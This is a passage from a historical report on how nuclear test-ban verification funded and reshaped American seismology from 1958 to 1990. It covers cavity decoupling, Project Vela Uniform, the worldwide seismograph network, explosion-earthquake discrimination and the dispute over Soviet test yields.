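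The later Nevada formula gives magnitudes of 3.92 for one kiloton and 4.96 for BLANCA's 19 kilotons, both almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' values. Seismologists had changed how they measured magnitude in the meantime, so this coincidence may mean little, but it doesn't support the view that only one side was skewing the data.

Barth finds that every scientist sided with his own country, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. As he reads them, the American instructions told the delegates to revise the estimates of what the network could detect, but not to stress technical difficulties. Fedorov, however, was determined to keep the 1958 conclusions. The governments had therefore decided which question the scientists would discuss, even if they let the scientists answer it.

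### Explosions in a large cavity

Edward Teller, the director of Livermore, distrusted any test ban with the Soviet Union. After the 1958 conference he asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to hide an explosion from the proposed network. Some of their ideas were fanciful, including a chamber that would expand like a lung. Albert Latter then returned to the idea of exploding the bomb in a large hole, which Bethe had examined and dismissed at the conference.

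A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently displaces the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure of the hot gas spreads over a much greater area of wall. The rock then stretches slightly and springs back, and the waves are far weaker. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

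If decoupling reduces the waves by a factor D, the magnitude falls by

Δm = log₁₀ D

A factor of 10 therefore lowers the magnitude by 1, and a factor of 300 by about 2.5. By Romney's formula, a 19-kiloton bomb would normally register 4.75. A factor of 10 would reduce that to 3.75, and a factor of 300 to about 2.3, far below anything the Geneva network could detect.

The size of the hole depends on how much pressure the rock can bear. If it can stand 50 atmospheres without permanent damage, the required radius is

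R = 33 Y^(1/3) metres

so a one-kiloton bomb needs a cavity 66 metres across. Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, sets out this estimate along with the rest of the reasoning of a government panel that checked Latter's idea in March 1959. Washing such a cavity out of a salt deposit would cost about a million dollars per kiloton. The panel's own theory gave a factor of around 700, which would let a 3.5-megaton explosion look like five kilotons, but the hole would have to be a kilometre across.

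The panel would vouch only for a factor of "ten or more". Historians, including Richards and Zavales, tend to quote this as about ten, though the panel presented it as a minimum. The panel had some evidence for a factor of ten, because one HARDTACK II shot had produced waves ten times weaker than another of similar yield without anyone trying to conceal it. Any larger factor was a guess. The panel knew almost nothing about cracks in the walls, which might greatly increase the signal. Its theory also predicted waves about 30 times weaker than those seismologists had recorded from explosions in the open air, a result the panel called a paradox.

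Bethe, who favoured a test ban, accepted Latter's correction of his work and helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation late in 1959. He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the argument implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. Project COWBOY's tests with chemical explosives in salt soon confirmed the principle but gave a factor lower than 300.

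Scientists studied decoupling at that moment only because Teller disliked a ban, but his motive did not make the physics wrong. This is steering as this report uses the term. A laboratory director who wanted a treaty might have asked the same scientists how to improve the network, and they would have spent those months on seismometers.

The government kept decoupling secret for most of 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to evade a ban. American critics of the treaty therefore had to base their public case on HARDTACK II, even though decoupling worried them more. The treaty's supporters could not answer the decoupling argument because they had not heard it.

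### The Berkner Panel's programme

At the end of December 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked Lloyd Berkner, who had helped conceive the International Geophysical Year, to find ways to restore the Geneva network's performance without adding manned posts. Berkner's panel, which also examined decoupling, included leading academic geophysicists such as Maurice Ewing, Walter Munk, Frank Press and Hugo Benioff, as well as Bethe and Romney.

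The panel reported within days. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* shows that the panel immediately noticed how heavily the Geneva design relied on first motion. It listed 13 other phenomena, techniques or refinements worth considering, and thought four were practical or nearly so.

Surface waves were the most important in the long run. Work at Lamont and elsewhere suggested that earthquakes and explosions produced different mixtures of long, slow surface waves. The panel cautiously estimated that seismologists could use these waves alone to identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to explosions of five kilotons or more.

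It also proposed filling the gaps between manned posts with automatic stations 170 kilometres apart. In earthquake regions such a grid could identify 98% of one-kiloton events, but it would need about 35 automatic stations for every manned one. The third proposal was to put 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. If the noise at each instrument were independent, adding their signals together would improve the ratio of signal to noise by

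√(100 / 10) ≈ 3.2

Neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise, so the panel expected an improvement of only 1.5 to 2.5 times. Seismometers at the bottom of holes several thousand feet deep, away from surface disturbances, might do ten times better.

In its final report in March 1959, the panel proposed spending about $18 million a year on research and new equipment, including modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. The panel also sought another $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear test explosions. Before 1960, according to Richards and Zavales, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* gives a similar federal figure, about $500,000 in 1957. So the panel was proposing to multiply the field's budget by at least 25, even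 without the explosions, and the Pentagon's Vela Uniform programme soon spent money on that scale.

Seismologists on the panel told the government, correctly, that their science had received less support than many others, but their own laboratories stood to benefit from this advice. Killian's instructions covered only the detection and identification of explosions, not predicting earthquakes or protecting buildings from them, the practical purposes for which Americans had mostly supported seismology before the war. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) summarises what the panel wanted as a single research package, "centrally directed and funded", on the fundamental problems of detecting underground tests.

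### Who wanted a ban

Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, leaned towards a test ban, as did most of the President's scientific advisers. Barth counts the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission among the opponents. Physicists were also divided. Bethe supported a ban, while Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founder of Livermore, opposed it. Physicists dominated the President's scientific committee, which had no seismologist until 1962.

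The agencies' replies to Berkner's first report show these differences. The White House aide Smith summarised the replies in January 1959 in *Note From Smith to Gray*. Christian Herter, the second-ranking official at the State Department, found the report "most encouraging". He wanted to publish its substance quickly and give it to the Soviet delegation, which suspected that the Americans had produced the HARDTACK II data to make the talks fail. He also proposed underground explosions for research, jointly with the Soviet Union if possible.

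Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, warned against relying on untested improvements. He would accept a ban on underground tests above about 20 kilotons and lower the limit as better equipment came into use. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being, which would leave his laboratories free to continue testing underground. George Allen, who ran the government's overseas information agency, also wanted to limit the ban to tests above ground, and he opposed publishing the report because it might confuse the public.

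Officials who disagreed about a test ban had different reasons to support seismology, so no single government aim explains its growth. Those who hoped for a treaty needed better seismology to make one possible. Those who doubted it could support the same research because it gave them a reason to wait, and because the country would need to watch Soviet underground tests with or without a treaty. McCone had a further reason, since finding out what seismographs could detect might require more nuclear explosions. In 1960 the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects to nuclear shots meant for seismology. The Soviet Union demanded safeguards against using such shots to develop weapons. The two sides could not agree on any, and the United States postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely while the chemical ones went ahead.

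## Project Vela Uniform and the remaking of seismology, 1959 to 1970

The Pentagon took up much of the Berkner Panel's advice within six months. On 2 September 1959 it began a research programme on detecting and identifying foreign nuclear explosions, and gave the funding to its new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which called the programme Vela. One branch developed satellites to watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere, according to *Vela*, a short history by the agency, now called DARPA. Vela Uniform was the branch for underground tests.

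ARPA worked mostly through other agencies. It paid the Air Force, which gave contracts to universities and companies. The Coast and Geodetic Survey installed and ran seismograph stations, and a group at the US Geological Survey (USGS) studied how seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust. The Air Force centre that secretly watched for Soviet nuclear tests gave technical advice, so the people who needed the results also had a say in the research.

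### How much money, and for what

According to Barth, the historian of the Geneva talks, annual federal support for seismology rose more than thirtyfold from the about $0.7 million that pure seismology received before 1960. Other figures for the increase differ widely because they cover different things.

The highest spending figure comes from Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, a talk to petroleum geologists. Spending had been $10 million in the previous fiscal year and was now running at about $66 million a year, which made Vela Uniform the largest American program of research on the Earth. The $66 million covered basic research, instruments, prototype stations, methods for inspecting suspicious sites, and underground explosions, including nuclear ones "where necessary". The United States then postponed the nuclear explosions, so actual spending for the year may have been lower than this rate.

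The National Academies put total federal spending on seismological research in 1961 at almost $30 million. Both figures can be right if more than half of the $66 million was for drilling, explosives and other work that wouldn't count as seismological research.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports that $202 million was spent on seismology before 1970, not adjusted for inflation. The total includes the cost of building and running stations and arrays but excludes satellites. It averages about $20 million a year over the decade, nearly 30 times the old level. Barth's multiple therefore describes the decade fairly well, while the $66 million was a brief peak.

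Research grew more slowly than funding. The National Research Council's 1969 review estimates that university and industrial work in applied seismology and related fields increased tenfold in the programme's first five years. Much of the remaining money presumably went into equipment and drilling.

Vela Uniform also trained a generation of seismologists. Charles Archambeau began graduate work at the California Institute of Technology in 1959. According to Barth's notes of an interview with him (*Charles Archambeau*, American Institute of Physics, 1998), he recalled that most of his classmates could not have afforded to study there without Defense Department contracts, and that oil companies were not paying to educate scientists.

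### The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network

Seismologists had long exchanged bulletins of their readings, but the paper records rarely left the institution that owned them, and each station had its own mixture of instruments. Both problems had hampered the Geneva talks. Richards and Zavales point out that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the BLANCA and LOGAN explosions had instruments whose response was known well enough to measure a magnitude.

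A seismograph draws an enlarged picture of the ground's motion, so the analyst has to divide by the magnification:

ground motion = swing on the record / magnification

A swing of 10 millimetres at a magnification of 100,000 means that the ground moved by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. If the true magnification is only 50,000, the ground moved twice as far, and the calculated magnitude is too low by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3. By the later formula for Nevada, that would make a bomb look less than half its real size. The magnification also varies with the period of the wave, the time between one crest and the next, so two different instruments can record the same earthquake differently even when both work perfectly.

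The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) removed most of this uncertainty by giving every station the same equipment. The design committee chose proven instruments over new ones, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. Each station had six seismometers. Three recorded rapid vibrations, one each for vertical, north-south and east-west motion, and three recorded slow ones. The designers left a gap between the two ranges of periods because the sea constantly shakes the ground at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds, and this motion would have obscured other signals.

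A switch changed the magnification of the short-period instruments by factors of two, from 3,125 to 400,000, without changing how they responded to different periods. The station sent a known electrical pulse through the instrument at the beginning and end of each record, so anyone who later read the record could check the instrument's response from the shape of the pulse. The clocks were accurate to one part in ten million, so they could drift by only about four thousandths of a second in the 12 hours between radio time signals.

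The Coast and Geodetic Survey set up 123 seismic stations, most of them abroad, and copied their records onto film for researchers everywhere. Six were already working on 11 October 1961, when they picked up the first Soviet underground test. Few people noticed it, and most lists of Soviet underground tests began with a larger one the following February.

The network was the most useful thing Vela Uniform built, and one of the cheaper ones. By 1967 the programme had spent about $9 million on it, less than a twentieth of its seismology budget for the decade. American institutions had added more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million, so the hosts paid about half the cost. These figures make it hard to accept the National Academies' remark that much of the $30 million of 1961 went on deploying the network.

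The records were open, unlike the Navy's depth charts. Keeping them secret would have been awkward because so many stations belonged to foreign universities and observatories, and a treaty would need evidence that other governments could examine. The Air Force still ran its own monitoring in secret. Archambeau remembered that most seismologists could not find out what Air Force experts told Congress about detection, because the testimony was classified.

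### Arrays of seismometers

An array is a group of seismometers whose records an analyst adds together. A P-wave, like the pressure wave from a bomb in the air, reaches the instruments at slightly different times, so the analyst first shifts the records to line them up. A signal of size s at each of N instruments then adds up to Ns. If the noise at each instrument has a typical size σ and is independent of the others, it partly cancels, and adds up to only √N σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

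Ns / (√N σ) = √N × s / σ

By choosing different delays, the analyst can also favour waves from one part of the world over waves from elsewhere.

ARPA decided to build seven small arrays in the United States on the pattern agreed at Geneva. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, could apparently detect events of magnitude 4 more than 2,000 miles away. Identifying events was harder, and remained unreliable below the equivalent of about five kilotons. Seismometers at the bottom of deep holes had a signal-to-noise ratio five or ten times better than those at the surface.

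The Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana was far more ambitious, with over 500 seismometers in 21 clusters spread across 200 kilometres. A P-wave from 10,000 kilometres away comes up steeply and sweeps across the surface at roughly 24 kilometres a second, so it takes about eight seconds to cross the array. In the ideal case, 500 instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √500, or about 22, which would lower the smallest detectable magnitude by about 1.3.

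An array works best when the noise differs from one instrument to the next but the signal stays the same. Instruments placed close together pick up the same noise, while those placed far apart sit on different rock, which changes the signal. Archambeau thought the array was a vast waste of money for this reason. The idea came from underwater sound, and the crust is much less uniform than the sea. He recalled in an interview that other academic seismologists agreed, and that Carl Romney, the Air Force's leading seismologist, had also opposed it. But the notes of that interview also describe the array as a powerful tool in the end, and recording on magnetic tape let computers process earthquake signals in ways that were impractical with paper records.

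Oil prospectors had been adding seismic records together for years. According to the 1969 review, earthquake seismologists could do the same only when Vela Uniform provided the funds, so in this case the program paid for an existing technique rather than prompting a new idea.

### Explosions as experiments

Seismologists have to work out where and when an earthquake began from the same waves they want to study. For a planned explosion they know both in advance, so they can measure how fast the waves travelled. Researchers used chemical and nuclear shots, along with WWSSN records, to revise the travel-time tables that Jeffreys, Gutenberg and Richter had published before the war.

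GNOME, a three-kiloton nuclear explosion in New Mexican salt in December 1961, showed how badly this research was needed. Specialists had expected explosions in salt to produce seismic waves about two and a half times weaker than those in Nevada's soft volcanic rock. Instead, GNOME's waves were stronger than those from LOGAN, a five-kiloton explosion in that rock, and stations recorded them in Japan and Sweden. The calculated position was also wrong, because seismic waves cross the crust at different speeds in different regions. A Soviet proposal would have let inspectors search 200 square kilometres around the estimated site, a circle about eight kilometres in radius, but the real site lay outside it. The calculated depth was 130 kilometres, although the bomb was only about 350 metres down, so analysts relying on that figure would have called the explosion an earthquake.

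Later work found that a bomb in loose sediment produces waves only a seventh as large as the same bomb would in Nevada's volcanic rock, and a fourteenth as large as it would in granite. These differences lower the magnitude by about 0.8 and 1.1. A country could exploit this to hide a test, though the ground above would probably collapse and leave a visible hole. Hiding a bomb in a big cavity looked harder than Latter's theory had suggested. Project DRIBBLE planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging.

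Other results made a ban look easier to police. Earlier estimates of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936, which suggested 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. Better data lowered these estimates to about 40 and 170. Congress learned of these findings in 1962, but doubts about verification still helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

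### Comparing two magnitudes

The first-motion test, on which the Geneva experts had relied, proved very unreliable. The test that replaced it compares two magnitudes of the same event: body-wave magnitude (m_b), measured from P-waves with periods of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (M_s), measured from surface waves with periods of about 20 seconds. An explosion has a much smaller M_s than an earthquake with the same m_b.

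Earthquakes produce long, slow waves far more effectively than bombs do, partly because the slip in an earthquake can last for seconds, along a fault that may be kilometres long. A bomb releases its energy in a fraction of a second, in a small space.

Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, came close to the method early on. He noticed that distant records of nuclear explosions often had a strong P-wave and no S-wave, and called this the "lonesome P". This sign was unreliable because many explosions did produce S-waves. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. Among events with short-period waves of the same size, most earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

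An American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands, LONGSHOT, gives a numerical example. Its M_s was 3.9. An earthquake with the same m_b would have had an M_s of about 6.1, so the difference is

6.1 − 3.9 = 2.2

and the explosion's surface waves were 10^2.2, or about 160, times smaller than an earthquake's. The standard formula for surface-wave magnitude shows what this means at a station:

M_s = log₁₀(A / T) + 1.66 log₁₀ Δ + 3.3

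where A is the ground's movement in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), T the period in seconds, and Δ the distance in degrees around the globe. At 50 degrees, or about 5,600 kilometres, an M_s of 6.1 means that the ground moves by about 19 micrometres. An M_s of 3.9 means 0.12 micrometres. The analyst has to find that tiny movement in the noise, or at least show that a larger one is missing.

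A study of Nevada explosions and earthquakes, completed in 1971 but not released for several years, found a narrower gap, averaging 0.8 magnitude units, which makes the earthquakes' surface waves about six times larger. Even so, the two groups stayed separate below m_b 4. Seismologists could apply the method worldwide to events of m_b 4.5 or more using WWSSN records. They needed it for only about a tenth of those events, because the rest were too deep or too far out to sea to be bombs.

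Richards and Zavales judge that this would have been enough to police a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75, the threshold discussed in 1960, with some additional stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia. The method matured too late to affect the 1963 treaty. It also depended partly on earlier military funding. Lamont had built the first successful long-period seismographs in the early 1950s with Defense Department funds, according to *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014). Scientists used them to study the Earth's structure and to look for bomb tests.

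### Earthquakes and moving plates

Although first motion was a poor way to identify small explosions, it became very useful for studying large earthquakes. An analyst marks whether each station's first P-wave was a push or a pull, then traces the wave back to find the direction in which it left the earthquake. Two planes at right angles should separate the pushes from the pulls. One of them is the fault, and the pattern also shows which way each side moved. Before the WWSSN, about 20% of the readings contradicted the published solutions, often too many to distinguish between interpretations. With WWSSN records, the share fell below 1%.

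In 1967 Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Lamont, used this improvement to test J. Tuzo Wilson's theory of how the sea floor moves between segments of a mid-ocean ridge. The segments are offset from one another along long cracks called fracture zones. Wilson, who had named such cracks transform faults in 1965, argued that new sea floor spreads outwards from each segment. If you stood at a fracture zone between two segments, with the one on your side to your left and the one on the far side to your right, the floor on your side would be moving right and the floor opposite would be moving left, each away from its own segment. The older and more intuitive explanation was that the ridge was once a single line and the far side slid to the right. The two theories predicted slip in opposite directions, so a single well-recorded earthquake could distinguish them.

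Sykes studied 17 earthquakes, ten of them on fracture zones. All ten had slipped the way Wilson predicted.

A year later Bryan Isacks, Jack Oliver and Sykes, all at Lamont, brought the earthquake evidence together in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics*. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that analysts routinely located and the precision of those locations had both increased by a factor of three to five. On a map the earthquakes formed narrow belts around large quiet areas, which were the plates. Earthquakes under the deep-sea trenches showed one plate sliding beneath another and sinking into the mantle. A later survey of deep earthquakes found that the sinking slabs are stretched at middle depths and squeezed further down, which suggests they sink under their own weight until stronger rock resists them.

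The 1969 review, written by a committee that Oliver chaired, calls the ridge earthquakes "the clinching arguments" for sea-floor spreading, although magnetic stripes had already persuaded many geologists. The stripes showed where the floor had been and how fast it had moved, but earthquakes showed the movement as it happened and supplied most of the evidence on where old sea floor goes.

Researchers tested continental drift with data that ARPA had paid for with another purpose in mind. Civilian patrons would probably not have built the same network in 1960, since they were reluctant to maintain it even after it had proved its worth. When Vela Uniform began to withdraw its support after 1967, the WWSSN cost less than $1 million a year to run. The civilian agency responsible for it still could not get enough money, and the network nearly failed before the National Science Foundation agreed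 to pay part of the cost.

### Distant waves and regional waves

Seismic waves are strong on both sides of the shadow zone, which the delegations at Geneva had disagreed about. The Geneva experts had planned control posts inside the Soviet Union, many of them within about 1,000 kilometres of possible tests, close enough to record the waves on the near side of the zone. The Soviet Union allowed no such stations, and the 1963 treaty did not require any. For decades, therefore, the United States monitored Soviet tests mostly from more than 2,000 kilometres away, and seismologists intensively studied the waves that travel that far.

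Regional waves, which travel through the crust over shorter distances, got less attention. They are the strongest signals from a small explosion, so they matter most for a complete test ban. Researchers had to return to them when negotiations for such a ban resumed in the 1990s. Distant waves lose most of their high frequencies on the way. In an interview held by the American Institute of Physics, a seismologist recalled that there had been very little earlier work on higher frequencies, which later became a rich area for test-ban verification.

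Regional waves were only partly neglected. Brune's 1963 comparison used them, and Vela Uniform paid the USGS to study the crust through which they travel. There was also a scientific reason to prefer distant waves. They pass through the deep Earth, which had interested academic seismologists since before the war. Regional waves depend on the local crust, so results from Nevada might not have applied in Kazakhstan. ARPA's needs and the researchers' interests both favored distant waves, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. But the change from the 1958 plans followed from Soviet policy on access, which neither ARPA nor the seismologists had chosen.

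### Who paid for earthquake safety

The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, had been measuring strong ground motion since 1932, and by 1967 its parent agency maintained 186 strong-motion instruments, 144 of them in California. Oregon State University's *The Federal Government and Earthquakes* overlooks this work when it says that the Cold War drove federal funding for seismology and that concern about earthquake hazards played no part.

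The coverage was still poor. Seismologists knew Alaska was in danger, but it had no such instrument when one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck in March 1964. By 1969 nobody had recorded the shaking close to the source of a great earthquake, and engineers relied most on a 1940 record from El Centro, California. They also knew little about how soil behaves when it shakes, which the 1969 review describes as one of the major obstacles to designing safer buildings.

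Earthquake safety had other funders, but they paid much less. California regulated the construction of its schools and later added earthquake rules to its building code. By the mid-1970s the National Science Foundation had the main federal responsibility for earthquake-engineering research, according to the USGS. The Panel on Strong-Motion Seismology asked for many more instruments and $4 million, about a fifth of what Vela Uniform had spent on seismology in an average year. Federal auditors at the GAO also reported that earthquake engineering needed more research. Congress did not pass a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards until 1977. One geologist, in USGS's *Open-File Report 96-260*, remembered thirteen years of struggle before it passed.

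None of this shows that Vela Uniform took money away from earthquake safety. Federal support for seismology had been tiny before 1959, so there was little to take, and some of the new expertise later went into hazard research. For example, the USGS group that had mapped the crust for Vela Uniform moved to California in 1965 and 1966 to study natural earthquakes. The programme more plausibly competed with earthquake safety for people, since Archambeau remembered many of his colleagues specialising in work related to it.

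Underground nuclear tests shake the ground much as earthquakes do, so engineers could also have used them to find out how full-sized buildings and dams respond to shaking. The Atomic Energy Commission was willing to let them use explosions it had planned for other purposes, but by 1969 hardly anyone had done so.

### Did seismologists keep control?

Barth, as quoted by Doel, answered that "seismologists did not lose control of their discipline, despite massive DOD interests". Michael Aaron Dennis, who regards seismology as an applied subject from the start, replied that "there was no field to distort".

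The way Vela Uniform commissioned research supports Barth's view. Bates welcomed unsolicited proposals from American and foreign universities and companies. His list of unsolved problems included the layering of the Earth's crust, which had interested seismologists for half a century. Archambeau recalled that the calls for proposals covered nearly everything a seismologist might want to do, and he thought it was hard to find a topic of no use to the programme. He believed the new research on what happens at the source of an earthquake came from the scientists' own interests rather than from guidance in Washington.

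His testimony needs careful reading because it is one man's memory after more than thirty years, preserved in an interviewer's notes, and Vela Uniform had made his career. But he also campaigned for a test ban, fell out with the Air Force and accused its managers of caring little whether anyone solved the detection problem. He did not say that they had dictated his research, though his grievances gave him every reason to.

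He did remember limits. Air Force officials discouraged him from pursuing one approach he believed would work. Brune had objected to government contracts because he suspected officials did not want a solution. Later, mostly in the 1980s, some colleagues avoided joint work with Soviet scientists for fear of losing their contracts.

Dennis is right that Barth's claim of control means little unless seismology was once more independent. But his reply is weaker than it seems, because not all of the pre-war work was applied, and a patron can steer an applied science from one application to another. Before the war, American seismologists worked largely on local earthquakes and oil, but by 1965 the best-equipped were studying seismic waves from the other side of the world.

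The two historians are also partly answering different questions. Seismologists had considerable freedom to choose problems within Vela Uniform, because detecting bombs required so much basic knowledge of the Earth. They had much less influence over how long the money would last. By 1969 ARPA was changing the programme's emphasis, and the National Research Council's committee, whose work ARPA helped sponsor, warned that support for basic research in seismology was falling markedly.

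## Falling budgets and the dispute over Soviet yields, 1970 to 1990

ARPA's spending on seismology fell by almost three-quarters in the 1970s. The National Research Council's annual figures for the agency cover basic seismological research and array development, but not the cost of running the Air Force's own monitoring network. The last column below adjusts some of these figures for inflation, using the American consumer price index.

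| Year | Budget | In 1970 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $31 million | $31 million |
| 1974 | $10 million | $8 million |
| 1979 | $8 million | $4 million |
| 1982 | $18 million | $7 million |
| 1987 | $16 million | $5 million |

Some of the decline came from ARPA having finished its largest arrays. Universities received around $6 million a year from the agency until 1983. That was a fifth of the budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979, so most of the cuts fell elsewhere. But inflation cut the value of that funding by nearly half during the 1970s.

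ARPA's seismology budget did not track the government's need for the science. In 1974 the United States signed a treaty that it could check only by measuring the size of Soviet explosions from abroad, but the budget stayed at or below $12 million for the rest of the decade.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Many academics blamed Congress for the decline in Pentagon funding for their research. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the military procurement law for 1970, barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress soon relaxed this to require only a "potential relationship" in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an article in the activist magazine Science for the People that called for restoring the restriction, quotes George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research.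 In 1980 he answered "No, absolutely not" to the question academics always asked him first, which was whether the amendment had stopped the Pentagon from supporting basic research.

Pentagon spending on basic research fell by nearly half, after inflation, between its peak in 1965–66 and the mid-1970s. The fall began well before the amendment, and ARPA started to withdraw from the WWSSN in 1967. Research on detecting Soviet bombs had an obvious military function, so the law gave no reason to cut it. The amendment therefore explains little about the cuts, at least in seismology. It may have changed how scientists talked about their work, since for a time those with Pentagon grants could not easily call their research pure curiosity, as many oceanographers had.

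### Civilian money for seismology

The US Geological Survey took over the WWSSN in 1973 and kept it running on a small budget. In 1977 Congress passed the Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act. The Act gave the Survey and the National Science Foundation a lasting programme of work on earthquake prediction, hazard maps and safer buildings, subjects that had been of little use to Vela Uniform.

In 1984 a group of universities founded IRIS, the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology, with support from the National Science Foundation. IRIS bought modern digital instruments for its members to share and began to build a successor to the WWSSN, which no university could have afforded alone. In the 17 years since ARPA began to withdraw, seismologists had kept their global network, but with ageing equipment.

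### Nuclear waste and the sea floor

Some oceanographers looked for a new mission. Charles Hollister, a Woods Hole geologist and expert on how sediment moves along the deep sea floor, proposed burying nuclear waste in that sediment. In the 1970s he described three years of research on the idea in Oceanus, the institution's magazine. He favoured clay in the middle of a tectonic plate, far from most earthquakes and volcanoes, and under the centre of an ocean's large circling currents, where there is relatively little life. Radioactive particles tend to stick to this clay, and the buried waste would have to pass through metres of it before reaching the water, unlike the waste that the Atomic Energy Commission had considered dumping in the 1950s.

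The Department of Energy paid for the research. In 1989 Hollister became a vice president of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where he helped raise funds. According to the institution, many people considered him the father of the idea. Oreskes's *From Expertise to Advocacy* treats the case as a move from expert advice to campaigning. The MBLWHOI Library keeps the communications director's papers on the subject, from 1991 to 1993, under "Controversial Projects".

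Hollister stood to gain from the policy, but that does not make him wrong about the clay. The Department of Energy stopped funding the research in 1986, yet he was still promoting seabed burial in 1998. The Wilson Quarterly's *30,000 Tons beneath the Sea* summarises his article of that year. At the time, more than 30,000 tons of waste lay in temporary storage at American power stations, and the planned repository in Nevada was stalled. His persistence suggests that he believed in the idea, though he may also have hoped to revive the funding.

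### A legal explosion that looked illegal

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from April 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that seismology had little influence on the limit. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American offer before the Soviets could reply. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it.

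Stations all over the world could detect explosions of this size and distinguish them from earthquakes, so the dispute was over their yield. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is cooler and lets more through. American experts had known since the mid-1960s that such differences could make them overestimate yields. The Nevada formula put the LONGSHOT test in Alaska at 300 kilotons, but its yield was 80.

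The formulas for the two sites, as Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give them, show the size of the problem. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, exactly at the legal limit, has a magnitude of

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ 150 = 6.082

An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude gets

log₁₀ Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669

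so Y is about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on how large the correction is.

| Correction to the magnitude | Yield the analyst calculates | Who used or supported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 467 kilotons | US government until 1977 |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons | US government from 1977 |
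| 0.4 | 150 kilotons | Lower end of what critics thought the evidence supported |

These yields are only illustrations, because the government kept the constants in its own formula secret.

### How the government chose 0.2

The evidence for a larger correction had come from Defense Department researchers, who showed in the early 1970s that Soviet explosions sent out stronger P-waves than American ones of the same size. The department cleared their papers for publication, but according to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the government refused to accept the conclusion. Jack Evernden, who had done some of the early work, was by then at the US Geological Survey.

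When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure it would never underestimate a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh say the government never gave its reasons. By their account, the correction was 0.2, when the evidence of the time supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

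By May 1986 the government had changed the figure again. That month Paul Richards, a seismologist at Lamont, told a congressional committee that the government's position had recently moved towards the critics' view. Censors cut some of his words before releasing the testimony. A year later Evernden and Marsh thought the government was only then approaching the right value.

Three kinds of measurement supported a larger correction. Surface waves with a period of 20 seconds lose little energy in the hot mantle, so they give a separate estimate of yield. For 33 Soviet explosions, uncorrected P-waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. The two estimates agreed if the correction was about 0.35 for the Soviet Union's Arctic test site and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also slows P-waves down, and their arrival times also implied a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.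 A method based on the mix of frequencies in the waves gave 0.35.

Another argument came from the CIA's estimates of Soviet missile warheads, which put several new ones between 300 and 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have tested hardly anything in that range before 1976, yet it seemed to have set off five explosions of 600 to 800 kilotons, for which it had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the same five explosions came to 400 to 500 kilotons. The argument assumes that Soviet designers tested their warheads at full yield, but it does not depend on any theory about hot rock.

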